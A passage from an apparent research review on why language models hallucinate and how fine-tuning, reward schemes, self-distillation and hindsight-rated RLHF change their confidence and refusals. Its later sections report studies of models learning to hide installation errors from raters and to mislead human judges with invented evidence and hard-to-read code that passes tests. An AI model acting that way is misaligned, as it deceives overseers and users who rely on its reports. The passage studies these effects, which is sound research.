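Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the same for unknown facts. Accuracy also fell on types of question missing from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving answers with no basis in its knowledge. However, they mainly measured how many known facts it now got wrong, and training could also have caused those errors by damaging its memory.

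### What models answer when they don't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, examined the habit directly. They proposed that a model that can't work out the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its loss by making the same "blind guess" for all of them. This guess is the probability distribution P that minimizes

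Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer for example i, and L is the loss. Under log loss, the best P simply matches how often each answer occurs among those examples.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached 50% B and 50% C, whatever the correct answer was.

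In a second experiment, on trivia, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The resulting model gave this reply more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned to random questions, gave the reply equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. Examples of admitting ignorance therefore help only if they match what the model doesn't know.

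When a model guesses blindly, the reader sees one answer with no sign of doubt. The same happens when a model copies the sentences of a doctor who had read the biopsies.

### Lost knowledge or learned bluffing?

Later work suggests that fine-tuning on unknown facts does two kinds of harm. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier experiment on Qwen and Llama models, with equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model had known before training rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

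Kaplan and colleagues attribute most of this loss to interference between similar names. In one experiment, they taught a model the countries of up to a million made-up places. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real facts fell by 39 points, but with codes it never fell by more than 4. They argue that if unknown facts simply taught the model to make up answers, both kinds of name should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

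Their explanation is that the network stores old and new facts in the same weights. In a simplified mathematical model, learning a fact about a new subject j changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

η × A × ⟨kⱼ, kₕ⟩.

The learning rate is η, A depends on the answers, and ⟨kⱼ, kₕ⟩ measures how much the network's internal representations of the two names overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece. As the researchers made the codes more like names, the loss from 10,000 new facts rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, then 7.2, then 10.3.

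The 15-point loss fell to about 2 points when the model was penalized for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. The paper calls this self-distillation, although the earlier copy has no extra information.

This is a good explanation of why models lose knowledge. It is less informative about bluffing, because the test questions were all about facts the model had once known. The model may also have learned to treat codes as a special case, so a habit of guessing about codes did not carry over to real names.

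There is better evidence of bluffing in *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), which used ordinary instruction data. Another language model split the training answers into individual claims, and the researchers tested whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could recall each one. They then varied the share of known claims among the facts in the answers, while keeping the prompts, the 1,777 answers and the 302 refusals the same in number. Afterwards they asked for biographies of 500 people:

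| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused | Correct claims in biographies written |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The training data for all three models contained the same number of refusals, but the two models whose training answers included unknown claims almost stopped refusing. This is consistent with learned bluffing, though the result comes from one base model, and the answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter.

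Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a possible link between the two kinds of harm. They trained models on the lives of invented people and measured how strongly the models used a person's name when answering a question. Learning unknown facts weakened this *attention* to the name, and a model that ignores the name can only guess. The damage was worst when every training example of one type of fact, such as people's university subjects, was unknown. Accuracy on known facts of that type then fell by more than half. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored attention to names and much of the lost accuracy.

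### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guesses

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it could correct the habit of bluffing, but only if the reward makes admitting ignorance worthwhile. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that rewards usually don't do this.

They first show that some ignorance is unavoidable after pre-training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, for example, a pre-trained model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to admit this, but most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model's best answer has a probability of 0.3 of being correct. Guessing then earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer instead costs 1 point, guessing earns

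0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4,

so "I don't know" is better.

More generally, let p be the model's belief in its best answer and k the penalty for an error. Guessing beats "I don't know" when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k/(1 + k).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, developers who want a model to answer only when its belief exceeds a threshold t should set the penalty for a wrong answer, k, to t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. Developers can also give partial credit, a, for "I don't know", which changes the threshold to (a + k)/(1 + k).

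Kang and colleagues had observed this effect in training. Their models earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it scored 0, they increasingly gave that reply, which has the higher expected score whenever a model believes its chance of being correct is below 0.6.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main rankings reward guessing. They propose that each question's instructions state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer, so that one model can adapt to all thresholds.

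Models follow such instructions only roughly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, tended to answer unless its confidence was below 38.6%. It adjusted when given a threshold, but it put too little weight on its own confidence and so declined somewhat too often. A model trained to decline when instructed may also fail to do so without the instruction. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

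Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared several kinds of training on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the model had to answer without looking anything up:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Copying true answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
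| Reward that treats "I don't know" as an error | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Copying, with "I don't know" labels | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |

Copying true answers eliminated "I don't know" and increased the number of errors. The three-way reward, which gives 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, cut errors by almost four fifths. It also reduced the number of correct answers. Some of that reduction is expected, because under this reward a model should answer only when its belief in the answer is above 0.5. It should decline questions on which its belief is 0.3, even though three in ten of those guesses would have been correct.

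The three-way reward can also teach a model to refuse questions it could have learned to answer. According to *KARL* (2026), many groups of attempts early in training contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the refusals score above average. Once every attempt in a group is a refusal, all the scores are equal and the model stops learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the abstention reward controls the trade-off between reducing wrong answers and preserving accuracy. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

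### Testing the model before writing its labels

The last row of the table shows the most direct fix. Before fine-tuning, developers ask the model each training question, often several times. They keep the true answer if the model answers well enough and otherwise replace it with "I don't know". The labeler therefore needs to know which questions the model can already answer, as well as the correct answers.

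Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half the facts were unknown. Accuracy on the test questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8% and stayed there even after 50 passes through the data. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at first, so the share of all questions it got right fell from 43.0% to about 36%.

Such *over-refusal* is common. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that this kind of training reduced accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on one set of trivia questions and from 24.65% to 15.93% on questions people had typed into a search engine. One cause is that questions the model represents in almost the same way can receive opposite labels. If it gets one right and narrowly misses the other, the "I don't know" label on the second also teaches it to refuse the first.

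Becker and colleagues used a more selective method. They removed from each training answer only the claims that the model couldn't recall, and replaced the answer with a refusal only when too little remained. This raised the share of correct claims in biographies to 56.2%, from 36.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the total number of correct claims fell by half.

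The researchers also tested the model on an equal mix of ordinary questions and questions that were unanswerable because they mentioned invented things. The precision and recall figures imply that it refused 79% of the unanswerable questions and 47% of the answerable ones, compared with 51% and 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the answerable questions may have been beyond its knowledge, but that can't explain every refusal. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of which asked for creative writing.

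### Unstable measures of knowledge

These labels are only as accurate as the test of what the model knows, and different tests disagree. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* that shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions could reduce a test's agreement with itself to around 40%. Different tests of the same model on the same questions agreed as little as 7% of the time.

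The number of attempts also affects which questions are labeled "I don't know." Wei and colleagues used that label only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 256 answers is correct. The question then keeps its true label, which trains the model to state confidently an answer it rarely gives. A test with a single attempt would make the opposite mistake more often, labeling as unknown three in ten of the questions that the model answers correctly 70% of the time.

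*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving each question a graded score based on repeated answers and weighting the question by that score in training. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) selects training examples using the model's internal beliefs.

### Labels that go out of date

An "I don't know" label that is accurate before training can become wrong during training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions it already answered well, then retested it on other questions. The model improved on 69% of the questions for which it had given the correct answer a probability below 0.5. If it can now answer some of them, the earlier labels train it to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore run a trial round of training first and don't apply the label to questions on which the model improves.

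Teaching a model new facts can also make it worse at judging which questions it can answer. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to seven models and asked each one whether it could answer various questions correctly. Accuracy rose in all seven, but this judgement got worse in six. They measured it with the same kind of ranking score used for the forecasters, on which guessing gets 0.5. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.52 while accuracy rose by 12 percentage points.

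To address this, they save several copies of the model while it learns the new facts and test what each copy can answer. They then train a separate set of weights to judge all the copies, using labels that match what each copy can answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward accurate judgements and appropriate answers. On questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had not seen in training, the full method scored 0.81, compared with 0.52 after ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts. But the model still classified 43% of the questions it got wrong as ones it could answer.

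The judgement also has to be kept up to date. Over three rounds of new facts, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for weights trained only in the first round, but stayed at about 0.80 for weights retrained in every round.

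## Reasoning models taught by a copy that has read the solution

For many mathematics problems, developers have a full worked solution as well as the answer. Fine-tuning a model on solutions it could not have produced carries much the same risk as fine-tuning it on facts it doesn't know. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the model instead trains on its own attempts, which is what "on-policy" means. A copy of the model with the solution in its prompt scores every word of each attempt. This can improve the model efficiently, but a copy that has read the solution has little reason to express uncertainty, and the model being trained may learn to stop expressing it too.

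### How the copy scores an attempt

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced the version called OPSD. The student receives a problem, such as finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and writes up to 1,024 tokens. The teacher is the same model with the weights it had before training. The teacher's prompt contains the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way.

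The teacher never writes a solution, however. It reads the student's attempt and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's. The loss is

(1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ p_T(v) ln[p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

where N is the number of tokens in the attempt, n is a position in it, v runs over the whole vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for v at that position. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimizing it has the same effect as minimizing log loss against a soft label, so the student again learns the average of the teacher's probabilities over cases it can't tell apart.

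Suppose that at one position the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.30 and "So" 0.70, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is

0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.20,

and training makes "Wait" less likely and "So" more likely. Zhao, Xie and colleagues noticed that teacher and student disagreed far more about stylistic words than about mathematical ones. They capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss, so that style would not dominate the training.

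### Three versions and their gains

Robert and Qader report that OPSD raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on the 2025 AIME competition from 36.7% to 43.9% at the best point in training, though accuracy fell to 41.1% by the end. The competition has only 30 questions, and they warn that scores on such tests can differ by up to 15 points between two random seeds. OPSD needs one short attempt per problem, while GRPO samples eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. An OPSD training step still takes about twice as long, so OPSD saves time by needing fewer steps.

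Hübotter and colleagues proposed SDPO within days of OPSD. It suits tasks that return feedback. For example, the student writes a program, the computer runs it, and the teacher reads the error message before scoring the program. The teacher can also read a correct attempt from earlier in training. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's instead of staying fixed. Robert and Qader report that SDPO scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

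Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, wanted to learn from stronger models whose developers reveal their actions but hide their reasoning. In their method, π-Distill, the teacher's prompt contains information about what a stronger model did on the same task, such as which customer records it looked up. The teacher carries out the task, and a single set of weights learns from two objectives:

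J = α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student.

π-Distill rewards the teacher for success and penalizes it for behaviour the student would be unlikely to produce. It also trains the student to reproduce the teacher's successful behaviour without the teacher's extra information. On customer-service and travel-planning tasks, π-Distill outperformed the usual method of fine-tuning on a stronger model's full reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning.

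### How doubt disappears from the reasoning

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, examined how a solution in the prompt affects a model's writing. They took 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between one and four times in eight attempts, and counted ten words that usually express doubt: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check. The last column, calculated from their averages, adjusts for response length.

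| In the prompt | Correct | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the model could see the full solution, it wrote 95% fewer doubt words. Much of that drop came from the shorter responses, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by two thirds.

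Kim and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Both training sets contained only correct answers, yet their effects on accuracy were very different:

| Fine-tuned on | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Responses written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Responses written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

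The responses written with the solution were only about a sixth as long, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of showing less working.

On-policy training did similar damage. When Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with SDPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems and gave the teacher full solutions, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about two fifths. GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's solutions reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In *thinking mode*, in which the model reasons at length before answering, Qwen3-8B lost 12% of its original accuracy and Qwen3-1.7B lost 46%. Letting the teacher follow the student did more harm, because the teacher became more confident as the student did.

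One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across total 999 and the three read down total 99. The model trained with SDPO worked out that the digits in each column must add up to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It never applied the second condition, which reduces the count to 45. The model trained with GRPO repeatedly checked for missed constraints and got the right answer.

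Kim and colleagues tested whether losing the doubt words could itself cause the decline. They trained a model with GRPO but penalized each of the ten words wherever it appeared, even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is the best evidence that suppressing the words does harm. But "wait" often introduces a check, so the penalty probably removed checks too, and their loss may be what reduced accuracy.

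### Why deliberation scores badly

Robert and Qader take the proposed mechanism from Shen and colleagues. The teacher and student are the same model reading the same attempt, so at the start of training any difference between them comes from what is in their prompts. If only the solution differs, the training signal for a token v is

ln p_T(v) − ln p_S(v) = ln [P(v | problem, solution, text so far) / P(v | problem, text so far)].

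This quantity, called *pointwise mutual information*, measures how much more likely the solution makes the token. In the earlier example it is +0.31 for "So" and −1.79 for "Wait". The signal is positive for tokens that the solution implies and negative for tokens that are useful only to someone still searching for it.

Kim and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The divergence between teacher and student was 1.9 to 3.8 times the average at "wait", depending on the form of the word, and up to 6.8 times the average at "hmm". Training on many problems doesn't restore the hesitation, because the teacher has read the right solution to each one. The student copies the teacher's directness without the knowledge that made it safe, which is an imitation gap.

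### Why the same method helped in chemistry

In chemistry, SDPO also shortened responses and removed doubt words, but accuracy rose faster than with GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how little the chemistry questions vary. A model that has practised a procedure many times has less need to question its steps. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test uses the same types. The programming benchmark on which SDPO did well uses the same 131 problems for training and testing.

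They tested this by varying the number of mathematics problems in training. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores while making responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On unfamiliar competition problems, SDPO hurt performance most when trained on the fewest problems, so the quick gains were specific to the training set. This supports their explanation, although varying the number of problems also changes how often the model sees each one.

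### Is the solution responsible for the gains?

Kim and colleagues' results seem to contradict the gains from OPSD, which were also in mathematics. But OPSD used a different set-up, in which the student answers directly with thinking mode off while the teacher has it on. Such a teacher could pass on habits of careful reasoning even without seeing a solution.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested this by removing the solution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B in the OPSD set-up, varied what the teacher read, and then tested the student with thinking mode on, using 384 problems:

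| Teacher reads | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| No reference | 1.8 |
| The answer to another problem | 1.7 |
| The final answer | 2.4 |
| The central method | 2.2 |
| Key steps | 2.8 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 2.5 |
| The full reasoning | 2.4 |

Training without a reference produced more than half of the largest gain. The polished solution added another 1.3 points, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, the full reasoning added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every version was worse than the untrained model.

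When Zhang, Chow and colleagues let the Qwen student write long attempts in thinking mode, the gains turned into losses for all three references. The same happened to SmolLM3 with the full reasoning. The training loss still covered only the first 1,024 tokens, so the attempts' style, their length and the share that the teacher scored all changed together. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-1.7B. With thinking mode on for both teacher and student, accuracy declined throughout training, whereas in the OPSD set-up it rose before falling. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* and also concluded that the method improves reasoning only under narrow conditions.

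The experiments by Zhang, Chow and colleagues also complicate the account based on doubt words. The teacher made words such as "wait" less likely in both set-ups, although accuracy rose in one and fell in the other. Excluding these words from the loss, or giving them less weight in it, changed how often the student used them by about 1% at most and did not improve accuracy. They tried this only in the set-up where training helped, so the result does not rule out suppressed doubt as a cause of the decline elsewhere. But it suggests that developers can't restore deliberation just by exempting a list of words from the loss.

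### Choosing what the teacher reads

Robert and Qader propose, borrowing a rule from robotics, that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it without the teacher. By this standard, a final answer is the riskiest thing to show the teacher, while hints and corrections are safer. A mathematical solution always follows from the problem, so "can reconstruct" has to mean that the student is skilled enough to derive it.

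Several comparisons support the rule. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distilled larger models into smaller ones. According to Robert and Qader, its student scored 63.0 on C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions, when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher had step-by-step hints with the calculations left out. However, Yu and colleagues found that even moderate hints led to small early gains followed by a decline when only the teacher or only the student received them.

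Kara and Ersoy gave the teacher a critique instead of the reference solution. The critique kept the correct steps of the student's attempt and rewrote only the wrong ones. Robert and Qader report that this beat OPSD with the reference solution by 5.3 points and GRPO by 16.1. With the critique, the teacher's probabilities change mostly at the steps the student got wrong, whereas with the reference solution they also change at steps the student got right.

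Other results fit the rule less well. Kaur and colleagues found that in models that reason at length, full solutions cut accuracy by up to 17%, while the final answer alone left the models almost unchanged. In experiments by Zhang, Chow and colleagues, the polished solution gave the largest gain. The safest choice seems to depend on the student and how it writes its attempts, but no study has compared all the options on the same models.

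Researchers have also tried to correct the teacher's probabilities. Robert and Qader describe a method called AR-OPD that combines a teacher that has read everything with one that has read only the first half of the reasoning:

q = p_half + 0.6 (p_full − p_half).

If the half-informed teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.25 and the fully informed one gives it 0.05, the student's target is 0.13. Training on such targets reduced the student's use of shortcuts that depend on the solution by more than 20%. Purified OPSD estimates the effect of such shortcuts with a teacher that is given the answer but not the problem, then removes that effect from the training signal. Its student kept using doubt words at a stable rate. DemoPSD ignores the teacher at tokens where its predictions differ too much from the student's.

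Kim and colleagues tried a simpler fix, telling the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible. The prompt didn't specify which steps the student should doubt. The number of doubt words in text written with the solution in view rose from 8.8 to 31.4, but a student trained with this prompt still lost much of its accuracy.

### Stated confidence after self-distillation

Counts of words such as "wait" measure a style of writing. A model can write "wait" out of habit when it is sure, or leave it out and then state low confidence. Kim and colleagues also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Under SDPO, the DeepSeek model became surer of its next token as its accuracy declined, with average entropy falling from 0.378 to 0.248. Entropy hardly changed in Qwen3-8B without thinking mode. Neither measure shows what the model would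 say if asked how likely its answer was to be correct.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, did ask. Their models ended each response with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85". The researchers argue that self-distillation should make these statements overconfident, because a teacher that has read a correct solution puts nearly all its probability on confidences close to 1, and the student copies them. They tested SDPO and a related method called SDFT, whose teacher reads an expert demonstration. They also tested a repair, CaOPD. The results for Qwen3-8B on science questions and on tasks that require software tools were:

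| Training | Science accuracy | Science confidence | Tool-use accuracy | Tool-use confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 67.6% | 99.6% |
| SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | 70.6% | 69.9% |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 66.2% | 97.3% |
| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 77.0% | 70.9% | 65.2% |

Zhang, Peng and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse. Stated confidence rose in every comparison, including those with a second model, Olmo-3-7B, but accuracy rose more each time, so the gap between them shrank. GRPO, which has no informed teacher, left Qwen3-8B with calibration errors of 0.169 on science and 0.304 on tool use, slightly higher than SDPO's 0.157 and 0.298. The overconfidence therefore can't come mainly from the teacher's extra information.

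The evidence of harm is clearer in how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. After SDFT on tool use, a correct answer from Qwen3-8B had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6%. Ties counted as failures, and there must have been many, since the average confidence was 99.6%. But the same measure improved in two of the other three SDFT comparisons, so the harm was not general.

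CaOPD keeps the teacher's guidance on the reasoning but replaces its confidence. The student attempts each question several times, and a program checks the answers and counts the correct ones. If six of eight are correct, the program writes 0.75 as the confidence, both in the response the student trains on and in the teacher's prompt. The hidden information then provides a label for the student's own chance of success, much as the biopsies did for the chance of cancer.

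Averaging before writing the number is important because a teacher that used the solution to mark each attempt would write 1.0 after a correct one and 0.0 after an incorrect one. A student that copied those numbers would state one extreme or the other.

The repair barely changed accuracy on science and raised it on tool use, but it did not always make stated confidence match accuracy. With SDFT, Qwen3-8B became underconfident on science, stating 38% confidence on average when it was right half the time. The main experiments used questions whose answers a program can check. For open-ended questions, the researchers propose an approximate success rate based on how consistent the answers are. The repair also trains a model only to state a number, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhang, Peng and colleagues measured whether self-distillation makes models less willing to say "I don't know".

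"I don't know" labels written before training can become outdated as the student learns. CaOPD avoids this by recalculating the success rate from the current student. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B first on tool use and then on science, its calibration error on science was 0.13 with CaOPD and 0.51 without it.

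## Advice models rated after the consequences are known

A teacher can read the solution to a mathematics problem in advance, but advice such as which television to buy has no answer key. Developers usually train models to give advice by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well with the reward model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that RLHF assumes raters can recognize good performance. Raters who see the advice but not its results often can't, so the model may learn to sound helpful instead of being helpful. One remedy is to show raters what the advice led to before they rate it.

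### Raters who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what an AI system did. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value to the rater, and o what the rater observed. The rater gives each possible course of events s′ a probability B(s′ | o) and judges by the average:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′).

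RLHF then maximizes average G_obs instead of average G. The rater's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs is above G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it is below.

Lang and colleagues define two harmful effects by comparing a trained system with the one that would truly be best. The trained system shows *deceptive inflation* if it causes more overestimation and looks better to the rater, and *overjustification* if it causes less underestimation but delivers less real value. In their example of overjustification, a PhD student spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

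In one example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software for a rater who sees only a log. Half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −8 because it takes longer to find, and skipping the job 0. A hidden failure and a skipped job both leave an empty log. If the rater thinks an empty log has a 25% chance of concealing a failure, the rater values it at 0.25 × (−8) = −2.

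| Assistant's choice | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 1 | 4 |
| Skip the job | 0 | −2 |

RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. Hiding them increases its reward unless the rater thinks that more than 62.5% of empty logs result from a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on their own version of this problem, the agents changed their behaviour at exactly the point the calculation predicted.

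Too much suspicion from the rater leads to overjustification. Suppose that successful installations normally leave no message, but the rater thinks the assistant skipped the job in nine out of ten cases where the log is silent. The rater then values a silent success at only 1. The assistant does better by printing a long log that proves its success, even if having to read the log makes the result worth 2 less to the rater.

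Lang and colleagues proved that when the same events always produce the same observations, any policy that RLHF favours but that isn't truly the best must show at least one of these two effects compared with any truly best policy that RLHF passes over.

### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that this kind of training can teach models to mislead real people. One 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

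For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. None of these rewards measured true correctness. The last column covers cases that the model got wrong both before and after training.

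| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding true correctness, using answers from people with no time limit for the questions and an average of 34 tests per problem for the programs. The models' answers improved, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often, which suggests that the weak reward caused the deception. But these raters could see the passage or program and lacked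 only time, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the consequences are hidden.

### Shopping advice rated after the purchase

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested rating advice after a language model has simulated its outcome, a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the main experiment, a shopping assistant sees the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the assistant which products meet it.

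A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, and judged which shop gave better service. It gave immediate ratings right after the conversations, and hindsight ratings after learning whether its purchase met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons and used them to train smaller Llama models with PPO, which relies on a reward model, and DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons.

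They measured the customer's real benefit as −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the benefit is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
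| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the model was trained with PPO on immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, yet at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable, because that is the only outcome with a score below 0.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of Llama-3-8B trained by DPO. Participants chose which questions to ask, read replies the model had generated in advance, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to return the product.

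| Training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Real benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have missed that one assistant was much worse. The purchases were hypothetical and there were only ten scenarios, but the difference in benefit was large.

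### False claims and the model's own beliefs

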